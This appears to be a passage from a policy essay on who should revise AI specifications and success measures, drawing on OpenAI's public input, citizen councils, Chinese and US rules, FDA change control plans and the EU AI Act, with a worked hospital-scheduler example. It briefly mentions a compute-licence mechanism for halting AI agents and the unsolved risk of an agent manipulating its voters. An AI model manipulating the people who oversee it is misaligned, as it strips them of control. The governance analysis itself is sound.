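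OpenAI's refusal on political targeting was defensible, because participants had ranked answers to individual prompts and had no reason to consider what would happen if campaigns generated millions of them. But OpenAI never asked participants whether the final amendments reflected their views, and it said that public input was less likely to change rules with higher authority. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that no user can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such surveys as a way to help "keep humanity in control", but OpenAI made every decision in this one.

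### Giving the public a binding role

A company can promise to obey a public vote but require a turnout too high for the public to reach. Facebook once let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. In December 2012 it held a vote on proposals that included abolishing the voting system. About 88% of those who voted opposed the proposals, but fewer than one user in a thousand voted, so Facebook went ahead.

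Random selection avoids the turnout problem. Kevin Frazier, writing in Tech Policy Press, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve two-year terms after three months of briefings. They would choose three AI constitutions from drafts submitted by developers, research groups and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models to follow one of the three. CAISI, a federal technical centre, could call the council back and suggest amendments if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

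A hundred people with time to study the question could make better decisions about aims than a thousand people ranking chatbot answers. But experts from government and industry would prepare their briefings, and the same centre would help compile the materials, vet the submissions and propose emergency amendments. The council would need its own budget to hire critics of both.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes that legislatures, agencies or publicly supervised professional bodies adopt the rules for AI systems with large effects on speech, opportunity or legal decisions. These bodies would review the rules on a fixed schedule. Anyone could petition for a change, and the body would have to answer. Before a major revision, it would publish its reasons and a guide matching the old rules to the new ones. People harmed by a decision could appeal to an impartial reviewer with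 access to the system's records. Abiri suggests a shared set of rules with local additions, because one text is unlikely to be accepted everywhere.

The duty to respond would improve on OpenAI's invitation to comment. A patient who asked the hospital to keep counting time in ambulances would receive a decision and a reason, and could show the reason to others if it was poor. But Abiri warns that consultation can become a formality that changes nothing. One test is whether the body ever adopts an amendment that the developer opposed.

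### Letting people switch the system off

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, describe a mechanism that a developer would find much harder to ignore, because it controls the computing power an AI agent needs to run. At regular intervals, supporters and objectors spend units of a special currency. If the people on one side contribute $c_1, c_2, \dots$, that side's strength is

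$$S = \left(\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}\right)^2.$$

Five supporters who contribute 4 units each have a combined strength of $(5 \times 2)^2 = 100$. One objector who contributes 36 units has a strength of 36, even though the five supporters contribute only 20 units in total.

The agent runs for the next period only if it meets three conditions:

1. An independent safety assessment permits it.
2. The supporters' strength reaches a minimum.
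3. The supporters' strength exceeds the objectors' by a set margin, which is usually larger for starting an agent than for continuing one.

Its computer chips then receive a signed licence for a fixed amount of computation. When the licence runs out, the agent stops.

The formula reduces the influence of wealth without removing it. Ten managers who contribute 100 units each would have a strength of 10,000, the same as a hundred patients who contribute one unit each. The mechanism also depends on checking identities. If the objector in the first example posed as nine people and contributed 4 units as each, his strength would rise from 36 to 324, enough to defeat the five supporters.

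The vote decides only whether an agent runs, so if the hospital's managers moved the clock to the nurse's assessment, patients could stop the software but couldn't restore the old measure. Threatening to stop it might persuade the managers to reverse the change, but carrying out the threat could leave the emergency department without a scheduler, which would hurt the patients too. Chandra and colleagues want a halt to trigger a pause and a review instead of an instant shutdown.

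They consider the mechanism suitable for agents with a limited group of stakeholders and reversible effects, such as one that allocates a city's resources. General-purpose chatbots are a poor fit because they have no clearly defined group of stakeholders and could cause catastrophic harm. Nobody has solved the problem of an agent that manipulates the people who vote on it.

### The case for the state

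A government can represent people who aren't customers, bind every developer at once, and enforce a promise after the company that made it loses interest. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". Its example is OpenAI, which announced personalised advertising in January 2026 after two years of insisting that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI.

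China's government already defines part of the measure. Its 2023 rules require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Under a 2024 technical document that has since become a national standard, providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

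A Chinese developer can't loosen these requirements when a competitor pulls ahead. But officials decide which criticism of officials counts as a failure, and they can change that definition without facing a contested election. People may accept a measure because the government adopted it in an orderly way, even if it protects the government from them, so public acceptance provides little protection. Abiri cites a study in which a formal legal basis made policies seem more legitimate to people in China, even when the policy was online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect.

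The United States has relied more on its power as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and the White House budget office issued detailed purchasing rules that December. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents such as system prompts and specifications. They can also avoid it by not selling to the government, whereas a Chinese developer that offers a service to the public must follow China's rules whether or not it sells to the state.

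However, a company that declines can lose government business. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic authorise "all lawful uses" of Claude with classified data, and Anthropic refused. As Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recounts, on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. A California court ruled for Anthropic in August, partly because it found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law and rejected the same constitutional claims.

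The law professor Thomas Lee argues that courts should not give AI companies constitutional rights in such disputes, because the companies would then have quasi-sovereign control over national defence. He would leave it to Congress to limit how the president uses AI. Lee's objection to letting a supplier decide military policy is reasonable. But if a government can punish a supplier for refusing its terms, the government's purchasing rules begin to work like direct regulation.

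### The First Amendment objection

American lawmakers could go further and order developers to amend their specification documents. McMullan and Frazier expect this to tempt them, because the documents affect every later stage of training, legislative staff can edit them without technical help, and an amendment on patriotism or child safety is easy to advertise to voters.

McMullan and Frazier's constitutional objection is that much of an AI constitution is protected speech, because identifiable people write it and a company publishes it as a statement of its values. Ordering the company to insert a sentence would force it to express the government's view. Courts presume that laws regulating speech because of its content are invalid unless the government shows that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers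 to print replies from political candidates they had criticised.

The government could answer that the document is a set of instructions for a machine, and that it may regulate such instructions more freely. McMullan and Frazier think this argument could work for provisions that almost any seller would adopt, such as care with medical advice, but not for those on which companies disagree, such as whether a model may report serious wrongdoing on its own initiative. They would also allow general rules about conduct and perhaps a small compulsory core covering matters such as obeying the law and not causing mass destruction.

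Other scholars see more room for regulation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a model can be regulated even if its algorithms or outputs are protected. The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not anyone's protected speech, though courts may still apply a weaker form of review to rules about them. These arguments mostly concern what models produce, so a document that people wrote could still receive strong protection.

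The objection may also protect some parts of the system less than others. McMullan and Frazier think a bare instruction to maximise profit expresses very little and has a weak claim to protection. If they are right, a law might be able to restrict a reward signal that makes a chatbot addictive, but not the essay on honesty that the company publishes alongside it. The reward signal is the greater danger to most users, so the state would still have useful powers.

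### When a government marks its own work

The reason for distrusting political control holds in every country, although the First Amendment applies only in the United States. McMullan and Frazier warn that a government able to rewrite a model's values today can expect its successor to rewrite them in the opposite direction. A government can also define success in a way that leaves out its own failures.

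Argentina's government published false inflation figures between 2007 and 2014. Suppose it had also required chatbots to be accurate and had defined an accurate answer as one that agreed with official statistics. That definition sounds neutral and might be sensible in a country with honest statistics, but in Argentina a chatbot would have failed the test for reporting an independent estimate of 25% instead of the official 10%. The government fined individual economists for contradicting its figures, and with this rule it could have had every model trained not to contradict them.

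Elections eventually let voters remove a government that does this, but voters may be relying on the same chatbots to learn what it has done. Elected politicians therefore have a better claim than a company to set aims for society, but they also have a stronger motive to abuse that power when the aim concerns political information.

### Dividing the powers

Users are best placed to propose changes, because they meet failures that no test covers. They should be told about each revision and the reasons for it, and be able to keep the old behaviour where that harms nobody else. They shouldn't be able to veto a revision for everyone, since they may like flattery or benefit at someone else's expense.

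A randomly selected panel is better suited to approving changes of aim. Its members don't depend on the developer's profits or need to win the next election, and they can hear from people who never use the system. The panel would be too slow to review every technical adjustment and would need outside experts to warn it when a seemingly technical change would alter the aim.

The state should make developers publish their measures and obey the panel's decisions, as far as the law allows. It should also pay for an independent office to compute the results. It could veto a revision that would break the law or put people in serious danger, if it gave written reasons that a court could review, but it should not write the replacement. At the hospital, patients could ask for a new measure, a panel of local residents could approve it and the regional statistics office could calculate the score. The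 health minister could block a measure that endangered patients, but couldn't move the clock to the nurse's assessment just before an election.

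## Can permitted changes be written down before deployment?

The hospital could divide the power to revise the measure among patients, a panel of residents, a statistics office and a minister, but they would still need to know who decides which changes. If they had to work this out again for every proposal, correcting a coding error could take as long as redefining good care. Medical regulators deal with a similar problem by approving some changes in advance.

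### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Getting one is slow for AI devices, which often improve when their makers retrain them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the median review in 2024 took 151 days for devices similar to one already on the market and 372 days for new kinds of device.

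Section 360e–4 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in December 2022, lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without seeking approval again. The device must be safe and effective without any of these changes, so a company can't sell an inadequate product on the promise of a later update.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

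1. A description of each planned change, specific enough to test. It covers how often the maker expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. A protocol for making the changes. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the maker will inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

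The plan should also commit the maker to withholding any change that misses its pass mark.

A plan can't cover a new intended use, and it can rarely add to the patient groups or conditions for which the FDA authorised the device. The guidance gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its maker retrains it as planned and finds that the software can now predict instability. The maker needs a new submission before advertising this ability, because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

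A maker that departs from its plan or wants to change the plan itself will probably need a new submission. If it releases a change without a required submission, the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 and still requires a new submission for changes outside the plan.

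The statute also limits gradual drift. A company can usually get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. But the older device cannot be a version altered under a plan, unless the FDA has since cleared that version separately.

### The example of Fibresolve

Fibresolve reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. Its developers describe the first update in a paper by Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

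| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without the disease whom it ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The plan set the pass marks in advance. Version 2 had to meet the same targets as the original, and the developers had to show that it was not ten or more percentage points worse. It passed, although the improvements are small enough to be due to chance. Ten points is a generous margin, since a version that was really a few points worse could also pass in a large enough trial.

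In this case the software changed while the measure stayed the same. A change control plan can therefore stop a developer from redefining success to get an update approved, but it doesn't help anyone decide when the measure should change.

Few makers use these plans. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024. IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list* gives 10.2% for 2025, though the two counts may not be comparable. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on research that calls the low uptake a "missed opportunity". One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative devices.

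### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, its provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that the provider must repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For instance, if the vendor of the hospital's software had assessed it as a tool for advising nurses, letting it assign doctors by itself would probably alter its purpose.

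The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance, assessed it and documented it. The EU's medical device law has no equivalent yet, though a proposed reform would add one. Because reassessment is costly, device makers often sell a model and never update it.

Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's legal duties, while the original provider only has to cooperate. If the hospital's technicians reprogrammed the scheduler to pursue a new target, the hospital might have to carry out the conformity assessment itself. That seems fair, since the vendor didn't choose the new target, but it also gives the hospital a reason to keep a bad existing target.

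The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules also delays these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to software that triages emergency patients and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices.

### Does a new measure count as a change?

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act deals directly with a new success measure for software that is otherwise the same. The answer seems to depend on who uses the measure and what for.

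If the hospital changes only the score it publishes, and the software still optimizes for the old target, probably neither regime would apply, because the software would behave as before. The managers could then start the four-hour clock at the nurse's assessment, and a device regulator would have no grounds to object, even though the vendor's fee and the staff's priorities depend on that score.

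If the vendor changes the scheduler's target, even by editing one number in a settings file, the scheduler will send doctors to different patients. If the FDA regulated the scheduler as a device, the vendor would probably need either a plan that covered the change or a new submission. In the EU, the change would be a substantial modification if the vendor hadn't planned for it and it affected compliance.

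Regulators are strictest about measures they rely on themselves. In an FDA example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, which defines the right answer for each patient. The company needs a new submission even though the plan covered the retraining. Ferrario and Hatherley similarly list an altered validation protocol among the changes that matter for an EU conformity assessment.

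A measure can also change when the AI model that computes it is updated. If a developer uses a language model to grade a medical chatbot, updating the grader can raise the chatbot's score without improving its answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for such graders. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update they choose because of a grader's scores.

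### What users can know about an update

Even a permitted change can mislead the people who rely on a system. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss "update opacity", when users can't tell why the same input now produces a different output. Their example is software that advises emergency doctors whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. The provider retrains it after the hospitals upgrade their scanners. Its overall performance improves slightly, so nobody has to reassess it, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. The doctors have spent eight months learning when to trust it, and what they learned is now partly wrong. If a doctor then misjudges a case, the provider can show that the software complied with the law and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

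Announcing every update would bury the important ones. Ferrario and Hatherley would instead have the provider measure how far the system has moved since deployment. If $m(t)$ is the list of its scores at time $t$, the provider informs users after an update at time $t_i$ when

$$\Delta\big(m(t_0),\, m(t_i)\big) > \epsilon,$$

where $t_0$ is the time of deployment, $\Delta$ is a distance, such as the sum of the changes in each score, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. Suppose the stroke software's accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, and the share of patients over 75 whom it would transfer rises from 30% to 42%. The distance is 13 points, which would exceed a threshold of five. But if the provider tracked only accuracy, the distance would be one point and the doctors would hear nothing.

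Comparing each version with the original catches gradual drift, but the list of scores is the weak point. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can determine which scores and thresholds are right, so whoever revises the list also influences what users find out. They recommend a short notice on the screen doctors already use, with a fuller record for auditors.

### A procedure for the hospital

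The invented hospital could adapt these ideas into a procedure about a page long. The numbers in it are reasonable starting points that the hospital could adjust with experience.

1. **Classes of change.** A correction makes the calculation match the published definition. A method change alters how the hospital measures. An aim change alters who counts, when the clock starts or stops, or what target the software pursues. A method change also becomes an aim change if it moves the past year's score by a percentage point or more from the version that the panel last approved. The regional statistics office classifies each proposal, and any three panel members can move it to a stricter class. This stops managers from calling a change technical or splitting it into small steps.
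2. **Proposals.** Anyone may propose a change but must declare any money that depends on it. The software may supply evidence, but a person has to sign the proposal. Patients notice failures that managers have no reason to report, and the panel can question a person about their motives.
3. **Approval.** The statistics office approves corrections and method changes. A panel of twelve randomly chosen residents, who serve for a year, approves aim changes by at least eight votes. Expertise matters more for methods than for aims.
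4. **Computation.** The statistics office calculates every score from the original records. It publishes each version of the definition with its date and a digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later edit. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes similar records for permits to use AI systems, in a scheme that remains untested.
5. **Veto.** The health minister has 14 days to block a change that would break the law or endanger patients. The minister must give written reasons and can't write a replacement. The panel may make a dangerous mistake, but a minister facing an election shouldn't choose the score.
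6. **Notice.** The hospital publishes a proposed aim change at least 30 days before the vote, and a method change 14 days before it takes effect. Neither can apply to a month that has already begun, so nobody can choose a definition after seeing the results. On the day of the change, a line on the scheduling screen tells staff which patients will move up or down.
7. **Parallel reporting.** The statistics office publishes the old and new scores together for a year, or for longer if a forecast or contract still depends on the old one. The hospital must keep recording the data for both. Readers can then see how much of an improvement comes from the new definition.
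8. **Settlement.** Forecasts, bonuses and fees depend on the version in force when people agreed to them. Corrections still apply, because they only carry out that version properly. This removes most of the profit from causing a change or hearing about it early.
9. **Emergencies.** If the measure is putting patients in immediate danger, the medical director may restore an earlier version or adopt a temporary one. It expires after 30 days unless eight panel members ratify it, and the director can't renew it on substantially the same terms. It never decides a payment. Patients get quick protection, and the director has no financial reason to invent an emergency.
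10. **Review.** A newly drawn panel reviews the procedure every two years. Amending it takes nine votes on each of two successive panels. Otherwise managers could persuade one sympathetic panel to weaken the rules and then take advantage of them.

### Three cases

On 9 March 2027 the statistics office finds a coding error in the hospital's records software, which miscalculates waits that run past midnight. A patient who arrives at 23:30 and sees a doctor at 04:00 has waited four and a half hours, but the software ignores the date and calculates a negative wait, which counts as less than four hours. The hospital reported that 8,400 of its 10,000 patients in February, or 84%, were seen within the limit. But 300 of those had waited too long, so the correct score is 81%. The definition hasn't changed, so the office treats this as a correction and publishes both figures the next day without a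 vote. A manager who received a bonus for reaching 83% in February has to return it.

**Excluding the hard cases.** July's score is only 78%, and the managers need 84% for a bonus. On 12 August they propose leaving out patients with several serious conditions, starting from 1 July, and describe this as removing unrepresentative data. July's 10,000 patients included 1,200 of these, of whom only 360 met the limit. Without them, the score would be

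$$\frac{7800 - 360}{10000 - 1200} \approx 84.5\%.$$

The statistics office classes the proposal as an aim change, because it alters which patients count, and publishes this calculation. The managers argue, fairly, that the patients who would be excluded often wait for specialists from other hospitals. But the new score wouldn't reward the software for getting them seen promptly. On 13 September, the panel rejects the proposal by nine votes to three and asks the hospital to publish a separate score for these patients. Even if the panel had agreed, the change couldn't have taken effect before October, and the bonus would still have depended on the old definition.

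**A change in what patients value.** On 7 February 2028 a patients' group proposes replacing the four-hour limit with one hour for the sickest patients, six hours for minor injuries and four for everyone else. In its survey of 1,200 former patients, 64% said they would accept a longer wait for a minor injury so that a sicker person could go first, up from 45% three years earlier. The statistics office rescores the 2027 records and gets 71% under the proposed limits, compared with 82% under the current measure. It estimates that the sickest patients would wait 45 minutes less on average and people with minor injuries 65 minutes more.

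The managers dislike a measure that makes the hospital look worse, but the panel approves it on 9 March by nine votes to three. The minister raises no objection by 23 March, and the measure takes effect on 1 April. The vendor had planned for this kind of change in its conformity assessment, so the software can switch to it that day.

In June the hospital scores 76% on the new measure and 77% on the old four-hour measure. A staff member who bet in January that the four-hour score would reach 80% in June loses the bet, partly because the software no longer optimizes for that score.

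### Delay and evasion

The patients' group waited 54 days for its new measure. If the four-hour limit caused two patients a day to wait dangerously long, that would be 108 patients over the 54 days. The medical director could have used the emergency clause on the first day, but the panel would then have had less time to hear from people with minor injuries.

Regulators could add a much longer delay. Suppose the FDA regulated the scheduler and the vendor's plan didn't cover the new target. If the vendor applied on 23 March and the review took the median 151 days, it would end on 21 August. The hospital could publish the new score from April, but the software would keep optimizing for the old one until the review ended.

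Managers can change what staff do much faster than a panel can change a definition. If a patient "arrives" on passing through the hospital door, managers can tell ambulances to wait in the street. Every record would be accurate, and nobody would need the panel's permission. The panel could count arrival from the hospital gate instead, but that change would take nearly two months. The settlement clause would help the managers, because their bonuses would still depend on the old definition. The hospital could refuse to pay for deliberate manipulation, but somebody would have to prove intent.

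The emergency clause can also be abused. The medical director may owe her job to the managers, who might want better press coverage during a bad winter even though temporary definitions can't affect anyone's bonus. Because "substantially the same terms" is open to interpretation, she could give in to pressure from them by declaring an emergency over ambulance queues in December and a slightly different one over staff shortages in January.

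Managers could also bring back a rejected proposal each year in new words. If every new panel had a one-in-five chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one of five panels would do so is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

Banning repeat proposals would prevent this, but it would also shut out a patients' group that lost narrowly and came back with better evidence.

The vendor could avoid the procedure by retuning the software and describing the update as maintenance. The statistics office could detect this by running the old and new versions on the same saved patient records, as Fibresolve's developers did, and checking whether the order of treatment had changed. The office would need access to both versions, so the hospital should require this in the purchase contract.
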